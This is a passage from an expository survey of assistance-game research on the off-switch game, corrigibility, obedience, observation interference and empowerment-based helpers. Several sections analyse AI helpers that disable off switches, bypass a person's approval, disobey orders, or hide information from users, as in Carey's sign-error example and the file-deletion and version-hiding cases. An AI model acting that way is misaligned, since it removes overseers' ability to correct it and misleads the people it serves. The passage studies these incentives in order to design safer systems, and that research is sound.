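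With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive, because describing a single outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the bits needed to find *some* acceptable outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. The theorem proves that the requirement grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and harder to achieve, but it doesn't establish how rare they are.

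It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one outcome's reward gives no information about another's. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a reward. Inverse reward design relies on generalising more widely than this, since a grass weight learned on one map applies to every map.

Where the assumptions do hold, the bound also applies to inverse reward design, because once the robot has drawn its sample of weights, the worst-case score of a path is a fixed function of the outcome, like any other proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should keep learning what the designer wants while it acts, but they don't establish when this prevents a catastrophe. They do prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a limited degree of optimisation that together do better than V₀.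 However, a designer can't work out from the proof how much optimisation to allow.

### When the proxy leaves out other agents

No published experiment appears to have tested inverse reward design with a proxy reward that omits other agents' interests, so the method's behavior in that case can only be inferred from its formula.

Suppose the kitchen robot can serve its owner quickly, for a return of 0.9, but this lowers her flatmate's return by 0.5. It can also serve her slowly, for 0.81, without affecting the flatmate. The robot doesn't know whether she wants the flatmate's return to count fully (w = 1) or not at all (w = 0). If the flatmate was away during training, both values of w explain the proxy equally well, as with the lava penalty, so the robot's belief about w doesn't change. The worst case is 0.4 for the quick service and 0.81 for the slow one, so a cautious robot chooses the slow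 one. Caution doesn't give it a comparable reason to help the flatmate, because slow service that also raised the flatmate's return by 0.5 would still have a worst case of 0.81, when w = 0.

If the flatmate was instead in the kitchen during training and the owner accepted the quick service, the robot's belief that the flatmate counts falls from 0.5 to 0.02, assuming β = 10 and that half of the possible proxies lead to each kind of service. The owner may not have been watching the flatmate, but the designer model treats her failure to notice as a choice. A designer who wants the robot to remain uncertain about other people therefore has to record which effects she checked.

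Other agents also make φ(θ̃) harder to calculate because each agent's strategy depends on everyone else's, as *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) argues that having several agents widens the gap between learned and true objectives. Both papers study learning from demonstrations, so they bear on written rewards only indirectly. He and Dragan's driving study comes closest to a test, but the other cars in it moved at constant speed and didn't react. The experts were also given a feature for the distance to those cars, which made the other drivers hard to overlook.

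## When a helper should accept correction

A robot that treats its written reward as evidence can still misjudge what the designer meant, and a person watching it may then want to switch it off. But the robot can't finish its task once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot built to serve the person would leave the switch enabled.

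### Act, switch off or wait

In the *off-switch game*, a robot is considering one action, whose value to the person is U. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. Both receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game. The robot can

- act at once, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it or switches the robot off.

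Suppose the robot thinks that U is +3 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 on average. If she never errs, waiting keeps the +3 and turns the −4 into 0, so it is worth 1.8. In general, waiting for such a person beats the better of the two alternatives by

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

This is 1.6 here, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. The argument works because her decision carries information about U. If the switch were flipped at random, waiting would lead to acting or switching off by chance, so its expected value could never exceed that of the better option.

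If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 1.8(1 − e) − 1.6e = 1.8 − 3.4e, which falls to 0.2 at an error rate of about 47 per cent. This robot should defer even to a fairly poor judge, because it is almost undecided.

### A helper that is already sure

Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good. With the same payoffs, waiting beats acting only if e is below 4(1 − p)/(4 − p).

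| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Error rate at which waiting stops beating acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 2.93 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% |

A helper that is certain defers only to a person who never errs, and it gains nothing from deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the person first communicates her preferences to the robot. If her rationality is limited, a robot that is certain will disable the switch.

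Waiting may also carry a penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies one penalty when the machine asks and another when the person checks its proposal. At p = 0.99, waiting for a perfect judge gains only 0.04, so the robot will go ahead without her if the penalty for waiting is even slightly higher than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that a designer should give the robot as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants, and no more. In their simulation, a robot received a noisy signal of a customer's preference and earned the most when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and earn less, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine instead learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. This removes the need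 for uncertainty about the person's reward function, but the designer has to get the machine's rewards right.

A robot with well-calibrated uncertainty may still have no reason to defer to a person if it has another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of such a source, along with calibration and human rationality, as a condition for deference. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time, and the robot can read her diary, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the diary favours the action, the robot's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.97, and waiting for her decision helps only if her error rate is below about 4.5 per cent, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the diary opposes the action, the belief falls to 0.07, and the robot does best to switch itself off without waiting for her.

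### A person who makes mistakes

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which the softmax model captures. With β = 1, the person would wrongly stop the +3 action 5 per cent of the time and wrongly allow the −4 action 2 per cent of the time, so waiting would be worth 1.69. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting is

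σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow U closely. The second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal and softmax assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

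A robot that receives many orders can also learn which ones to doubt. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who orders an action each round and a robot that estimates θ from her orders. They prove that the best robot follows every order if and only if she never errs. If she does err, the best robot's expected reward each round is at least as high as an obedient robot's, and the robot eventually obeys only the orders that are best for her. In their simulations, when the person was more erratic, the robot gained more in the long run from disobeying her but took longer to learn what she wanted.

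These results assume that the robot's model is right. Suppose the person in the kitchen orders coffee on nine mornings out of ten and tea on the tenth, and the robot treats the tea orders as slips and always serves coffee. If they are slips, this raises her average return from 0.855 to 0.9. But if she prefers tea on hot mornings and the robot's model doesn't include the weather, always serving coffee lowers her average return from 0.9 to 0.855.

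Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. A robot whose model lacked features the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than blind obedience. They therefore recommend

- giving the robot a model that is too rich rather than too simple;
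- using the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, which makes the robot follow a first order whenever some θ would justify it, and whose choices don't depend on the assumed β;
- having the robot obey for an initial period and check whether its model can explain each order taken alone. If it often can't, the robot should keep obeying.

With a trial period of ten orders, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results. It wouldn't catch the hot mornings, though, because an order for tea and an order for coffee each fit some preference in the robot's model.

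### An error in the robot's own code

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people need an off switch most when something in the robot is broken, and the broken part may be the belief that is supposed to make it defer. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky option at 54 instead of −50 when θ = 1.

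The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because it expects a reward of at least 2. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, so the pair averages −1.05 even with the best possible orders. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because no θ in the faulty model makes shutting down worthwhile.

If the designer hard-codes obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can reach the risky option by a path that avoids the switch. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected, an idea called *utility indifference*, works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, such as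 being able to reuse the switch's parts.

One reply is that the robot should also doubt its own reward function. Suppose the faulty robot allowed a 10 per cent chance of a sign error and assumed that the person errs 1 per cent of the time. A shutdown order would raise its probability that continuing would lose 50 from 0.05 to 0.84, and it would shut down. Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold for a robot whose prior and reward function are free of errors, but he argues against this reply that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is intractable. The check that Milli and colleagues propose has a similar gap, because a robot whose software confuses two actions may appear to predict every order perfectly and then carry out the worse action each time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers pragmatic inference as a route to corrigibility,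 but this also relies on the robot's model being sound.

Carey would instead put the shutdown command in a small module that engineers can verify separately. The module should override the rest of the system, and the robot should have a slight reason to keep it and none to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has a related aim. In its version of the assistance game, the person sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences about actions, and neither is supposed to influence the other. A robot that achieved this could stop without correctly estimating an action's value.

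Carey's objection seems right for a designer who has to choose a safeguard now, because a safeguard should not depend on the part of the robot that may be faulty. Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept correction only if the robot is working properly.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The person in the off-switch game knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the helper each see only part of the situation. In their main example, a helper has code that will delete some files on a person's computer. Only she knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the helper knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

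| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the helper always waits, she refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair then earns 1 on average. The helper's best policy is to run legacy code without asking and wait only when the code is modern, which earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the helper asked about legacy code, she would block that code on version 1.0, where it works. The helper therefore does better by bypassing her on legacy code, even though they want the same thing and she reasons perfectly.

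The effect disappears if the helper can tell her which code it has. She then runs it only in the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the helper can always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the helper can report everything it observes, or if its observations add nothing to what she can learn from her own. If she is the one who can report everything she observes, the helper never needs to wait.

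Partial remedies can backfire by making the helper wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the helper always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best helper runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another construction, adding one more message that the helper can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra information makes new combinations of decisions possible, and the best of these may involve less waiting.

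These helpers maximise the shared payoff, so whether bypassing her is a problem depends on what the payoff leaves out. Garber and colleagues point out that it may not capture everything she cares about. In the file example, always waiting is better if each bypass does her more than 1.5 units of harm that the payoff omits. The model also has only one round and assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff.

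### Limiting what the person sees

A helper can also influence her decision by controlling her information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. Even a helper that shares her goal may do this, but it never has to if it has no private information and she plays her best response. In one of the paper's examples, the helper turns error logging back on before installing software, so that she can tell whether the installation worked before she runs an experiment.

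This changes when the helper has private information. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a program and will install one of them. There are five, but only two work with her other software, and only the helper knows which. If she picks at random from the full list, she gets a working version 40 per cent of the time. If the helper hides the three incompatible versions, she always gets one that works, even if she doesn't realise anything was hidden.

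Emmons and colleagues prove that the helper has no need to interfere if it can send the user unlimited messages without penalty. They also show that how much information she loses depends on what she knows about the helper. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. If interference is judged by the helper's whole policy instead of by single actions, some optimal pair of policies never involves it. This result is of little help to a user who does not know the policy.

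A helper may also interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose it will later choose computers for her and needs to know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary processors. If today's choice is between two ordinary machines, it can make one look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. Free communication in both directions removes this incentive too. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because someone who knows the helper's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but anyone who trusts the display will believe something false.

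Communication doesn't remove the incentive that comes from human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. From a full manual she learns which setting is better and by how much, but from a summary she learns only which is better. If she is a softmax chooser with β = 1, she gets an average of 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. A fully rational person would average 4 with either.

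Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the person and the helper each saw different qualities and the helper could hide products. When the helper had no private information, hiding anything lowered the reward. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding some products. When the person chose almost at random, the best helper hid four of the five products, which left her no choice.

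They suggest that assistants could tell users when they have withheld something and let them override that decision. In the list of versions, labelling the incompatible ones would help her as much as hiding them, and she could still choose a version the helper had wrongly labelled incompatible.

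## Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers design helpers whose only objective is to give the other agent more choices. These helpers don't form a belief about θ or keep a list of candidate goals. The reasoning is that someone with more options is more likely to get what she wants, whatever that is.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals may wrongly conclude that she wants B and open only that door, while a robot that increases her options opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not add to her options, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

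### Counting outcomes in a corridor

Empowerment puts a number on such options. Over n steps from state s it is

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ; s′)

where s′ is the state n steps later and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about s′. The maximum covers every way she *could* choose her actions, including ways she never would. If nothing in the environment is random, her best choice makes every reachable state equally likely, and empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states she can reach. In a 10 × 10 maze that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe in *Empowerment*, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 cells in the most confined spots and 46 in the most open. For environments with noise, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014)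 points to an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Suppose a corridor is six cells long, with a door between the third and fourth cells. A person in the third cell can step left, step right or stay put. In two steps she can reach five cells if the door is open and three if it is blocked, so her empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening the door therefore increases the helper's reward by 0.74 bits. But if she starts in the second cell and the helper looks only one step ahead, she can reach three cells whether the door is open or blocked, so opening it adds no reward.

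Some of the methods below use *effective* empowerment, which replaces the maximum with people's actual behaviour. This is easier to estimate because it needs only records of what people do. It ignores options that nobody uses, but it can also miss options that people need. Suppose half the people in the corridor always walk left and half always walk right, pushing at the door if it is blocked. After two steps, those who went left are in the first cell, and those who went right are in the fifth if the door is open or the third if it is not. In both cases, a person's direction determines where she ends up, so effective empowerment is 1 bit. A helper that maximises it therefore has no reason to open the door, although half the people want to go through.

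### Assistance via empowerment

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the helper has:

R = R_original + c × E(person's state)

R_original covers things unrelated to the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on empowerment. Empowerment is slow to compute in continuous environments, so the method also uses a rough substitute: the helper simulates several random futures from the present state and measures the variance of their final states.

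Du and colleagues' first test used a grid where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but can't move the heavy blocks around her. The helper can move the blocks but doesn't see the goal. They ran 100 trials of each case and counted a trial as a failure after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Helper | Person boxed into a corner | Person boxed in at the centre |
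|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Maximises the variance substitute | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no further evidence, and neither made further progress. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment would free the goal, since moving the block gives the person more room. The scenarios suit empowerment, though, because the person starts out trapped and moving almost any block away from her helps.

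The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A copilot could alter the player's commands but could not see the flags. Two versions of the copilot earned reward for landing in the right place, and one of them also earned the variance bonus. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it (p < 0.0001). They found the game easier with the bonus. They also rated their control over the craft higher, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Several said the copilot steadied the craft but reduced their sideways control.

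This is good evidence that the bonus helps real people, but weaker evidence for helping without a goal, because the training reward depended on the true landing site. The bonus's weight, c, also mattered a great deal. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and settled on 0.001. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in steady flight has more possible futures than one on the ground.

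### Maximising another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' helper needs a simulator to try out possible futures. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted one that could learn by watching. Their helper maximises the discounted sum of a *leader's* choice, which they measure in three ways:

- discrete choice, the number of states the leader may reach in n steps under its own policy;
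- entropic choice, the entropy of the state n steps later, given the helper's actions, so that the helper gains nothing from its own wandering;
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action.

Their justification is that the best policies for most reward functions keep options open, the same tendency that POWER measures.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a leader to fetch an apple on a small grid, then froze its policy and trained the helper. In one layout, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open. It did so when its horizon was long enough and its discount factor gave enough weight to later rewards. In the other layout, the apple lay in a dead end and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stood in the entrance and shut the leader out, because the cells inside offer few moves. Franzmeyer and colleagues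 also tested Du and colleagues' method at horizons from 1 to 12 steps. With that method, the helper opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the dead end clear only at 1 or 2, so only a horizon of 2 steps passed both tests.

The larger tasks used immediate choice, which takes little computation. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper became about as useful as one trained on the leader's own reward. In another task, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers with different tastes. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34 per cent of the time when the helper acted at random, 8 per cent when it was trained on their rewards, and 7 to 8 per cent when it maximised their choices.

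In the third task, three hostile chasers tried to catch the leader in an open arena with obstacles, while three helpers tried to increase the leader's immediate choice. The helpers learned to get between the leader and the chasers, although their reward included no term for the chasers. A leader being chased has few good moves, so protecting it increased its choice. The chasers caught the leader less often than when the helpers were trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that this was because the leader receives its main penalty only when caught, while its choice changes all the time and gives the helpers more to learn from.

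However, the chasers' policies were frozen, so they could not learn a way round the defence, and neither they nor the leader could see the helpers. The researchers had also slowed two of the three chasers. In both this task and the foraging game, the researchers calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so the experiments did not test whether a helper could estimate it by watching the leader.

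A more basic problem is that immediate choice can be lower for someone with one clearly good option than for someone with none. In the kitchen example, when both cupboards are open, the coffee drinker steps left, stays put or steps right with probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, which gives an immediate choice of 1.28 bits. If she knows that both cupboards will stay shut, all three moves are equally pointless, so she picks among them at random and her immediate choice rises to its maximum of 1.58 bits. The measure rose with the leader's reward in the foraging and chasing games, but a designer would have to check this again for every new task.

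### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment:

E = expected sum over t of γᵗ × I(a_H at time t; s⁺ | state at time t)

Here a_H is the person's action and s⁺ is a future state, drawn a random number of steps ahead. Their method estimates this without a simulator. Two neural networks learn to tell which future states really followed a given moment and which came from elsewhere in the data. One sees the person's action and the other doesn't. The difference between their outputs estimates

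log [ P(s⁺ | state, both agents' actions) / P(s⁺ | state, helper's action) ]

and this becomes the helper's reward. In the corridor, the chance that a person will end up in the first cell is 0.5 before she moves and 1 after she steps left, so her step earns the helper log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between this quantity and the person's own reward. If J is her expected return, averaged over many possible reward functions and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for a discount factor close enough to 1

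J ≥ (e/β) × √E

The theorem holds only if the person follows the softmax model, every state is reachable, and her possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states. The people in the corridor don't meet the last condition, since they want only two of its cells. The bound is also loose for careful people. With β = 10, an effective empowerment of 1 guarantees an average return of only 0.27. Because J is an average over reward functions, the theorem doesn't guarantee any return for a particular person with unusual wishes.

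In the block-moving grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than that of Du and colleagues but reached a similar reward. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the older method did worse than a random helper. Myers and colleagues then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which the helper passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook trained by imitation. The average rewards were:

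| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random helper is the most informative comparison, because neither of the other methods clearly beat it in any layout. Effective empowerment improved on it by 21 to 40 per cent, a much smaller margin than its 18-fold lead over Du and colleagues' method in the cramped room. In one run, its helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. It followed the cook's lead even though a second pot was nearly full and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

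No real people took part. The method also requires the helper to see the person's actions and to learn by trial and error alongside her. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward that way without helping her.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to language models that suggest code as a person types. They argue that these assistants write too much. The programmer accepts a long suggestion, then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

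The method trains the assistant on finished programs. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model, given only the code before that point, to estimate the probability of the code that follows. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stays above 2^(−η). Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.5. The cumulative probabilities are 0.98, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.45. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

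The connection to empowerment is an inequality. The information that the programmer's next word gives about the rest of the program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word:

I(next word; later text) ≤ H(next word)

The user therefore loses little empowerment when the assistant writes predictable text for her. But choosing an unpredictable word doesn't always give her much empowerment. The word may be an arbitrary variable name that affects nothing else, and the assistant will stop there too.

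In simulation, one language model played the programmer and others the assistant, on 554 competition problems. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best other assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
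| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The other assistants were untrained models, some with a cap on length, and models trained on continuations of a fixed or random length. Empower did best every time, although its lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline, but in the tables only the most favourable pairing (28.2 against 9.7 per cent) shows an improvement that large. The tables also don't include a run in which the simulated programmer worked alone, so they don't show whether having an assistant helped.

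Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model capped at 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them (78 per cent) said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Empower made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so people accepted fewer from it in total, about 17 against 21. The results support the claim that people like an assistant that interrupts less. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved more problems with Empower. The version people tried used η = 4, which lowers the threshold to about 6 per cent, so it could suggest much less predictable text than the version in the simulations.

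### What takes the place of a goal model

The strongest argument for these methods is that they don't rely on a list of goals, which might omit the right one. A kitchen robot that only keeps the way clear would serve the person who wants water as well as it serves anyone else. It would also have less incentive to carry her somewhere it had chosen for her.

But the designer still has to decide which outcomes count as different, and that decision partly takes the place of a goal model. If the state includes the order of a pack of cards, and the horizon is long enough to rearrange them, handing the person a pack adds up to 226 bits to her empowerment, while opening the corridor door adds 0.74 bits. A helper with time for only one of these would give her the cards. Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if people ignore the cards, but it depends on what they already do. Empower also depends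 on people's behaviour. It learns from programs that nobody checked for correctness, so it may complete a common mistake as readily as a correct line.

What a person wants may also leave them with fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to obstruct them. The same conflict arises whenever achieving a goal closes off alternatives, as it did with the hovering copilot. In the kitchen, the game ends when the person has her drink, after which she has no moves left, so a robot rewarded only for her options at each step would earn the most by keeping both cupboards shut forever.

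Changing the horizon does not solve the problem in general. A short horizon made the helper block the dead end, and a longer one made the method of Du and colleagues fail at the door. A designer can find a horizon that works by watching whether people reach their goals, but this requires knowing some of those goals.

Two papers propose better measures. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that the standard definition of empowerment ignores people's limited rationality, whether they can attain their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. Combining power matters because one person's gain may be another's loss, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. The measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) accounts for what people know about the machine's actions, so a door that a person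 doesn't know is open need not count as an option. Neither measure requires the machine to form beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

Empowerment currently looks more useful as a small addition to another objective, or as a fallback when goal inference stalls, than as the whole objective. The Lunar Lander study used it as a small addition, and the blocked goals in the grid support using it as a fallback. Inference is faster if the helper has a short, reliable list of goals.

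### Hiding the goal but keeping the reward

A designer can also train a helper without an explicit goal model by giving it the leader's true reward but hiding the goal, so that it has to learn what it needs from the leader's behaviour. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), an anonymous report, tested this in a grid with a wall, two doors and one key. The helper learned to help, but more slowly than one that could see the goal.

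The experimenters then placed most goals in the top row, so that a helper could do well by opening only one of the doors. To correct for this, they stored past starting positions and replayed the unusual ones more often. They tested the best helper from each kind of training for ten episodes on each row:

| Training | Goal in the common row | Goal in the rare row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0% |
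| Unusual goals replayed | 40% | 70% |

They also tried a reward based on Franzmeyer and colleagues' choice measure, and that helper learned almost nothing.

These results are weak evidence. The difference between zero and seven successes in ten is probably more than luck, but each row of the table describes one trained helper, and another run of the same method might have gone differently. The fall from 60 to 40 per cent could easily be chance. The choice-based reward may have failed because of the experimenters' implementation, a possibility they leave open, or because the horizon was set poorly. They also tried moving the goal during an episode to stop the helper becoming overconfident about what the leader wanted, but that helper mostly stood still. They had not fully explored a different reward when they wrote the report.

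## Protecting bystanders and serving several people

A helper can harm a *bystander*, a person whom it affects but isn't trained to serve. Suppose a box in a corridor limits a robot's user to three cells, and the only free spot for the box is beside a bystander. He can also reach three cells now, but a box there would confine him to the one he is standing in. Moving the box would let the user reach five cells, raising her empowerment by 0.74 bits, but would lower the bystander's from 1.58 bits to zero. A robot that maximises the user's empowerment moves the box, although nothing in its objective rewards harming the bystander.

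Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and colleagues study this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which they published in November 2025 and have since revised.

### What the bystander loses

Their model contains a user U, a bystander B and an assistant. Only the assistant learns, while the two people follow fixed policies. Let Eᵢ be person i's effective empowerment over the next few steps. The total under an assistant policy π is

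Jᵢ(π) = expected sum over t of γᵗ × Eᵢ(state at time t)

and the bystander's disempowerment is

D = J_B(reference policy) − J_B(π)

The reference is a different assistant policy in the same environment with the same people. The learned assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive, which means he would have had more influence over his own future with the reference assistant.

The bystander's measured loss depends on the reference used for comparison. At a single moment, the robot with the box takes 1.58 bits from the bystander compared with a robot that never moves the box, but only 0.79 bits compared with one that moves it half the time. The experiments used a randomly acting assistant as the reference.

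Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They define a *trade-off action* as one that, compared with the reference, raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both numbers are positive. Let η measure how much more often the learned assistant takes such actions than the reference would in the same states, with later actions discounted. Let ε be the most that all its other differences from the reference can add to the bystander's empowerment. Then

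if η × δ_B > ε, D is positive

With η = 5 and δ_B = 0.2, for example, the trade-off actions take at least 1 bit from the bystander, so the assistant disempowers him unless its other behaviour gives back at least that much. The harm therefore depends on how often the assistant takes these opportunities as well as on whether the environment offers them. But the theorem does little to predict the harm, because a designer needs both policies to work out ε, and with both she could measure D directly.

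### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called Disempower-Grid from 5 × 5 grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal and earn a reward of 1 for reaching it. The goal then moves to another open cell. Only the assistant can move boxes.

The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four capability levels and trained each assistant on one of two objectives. One objective was to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead. The other, called goal inference, was to help the user reach her current goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which each type of assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of up to 5 percentage points.

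| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference when the assistant had to stand next to a box to move it, but it made a large difference when the assistant could move any box. Greater capability did not always make things worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to pick one that happens to hurt the bystander.

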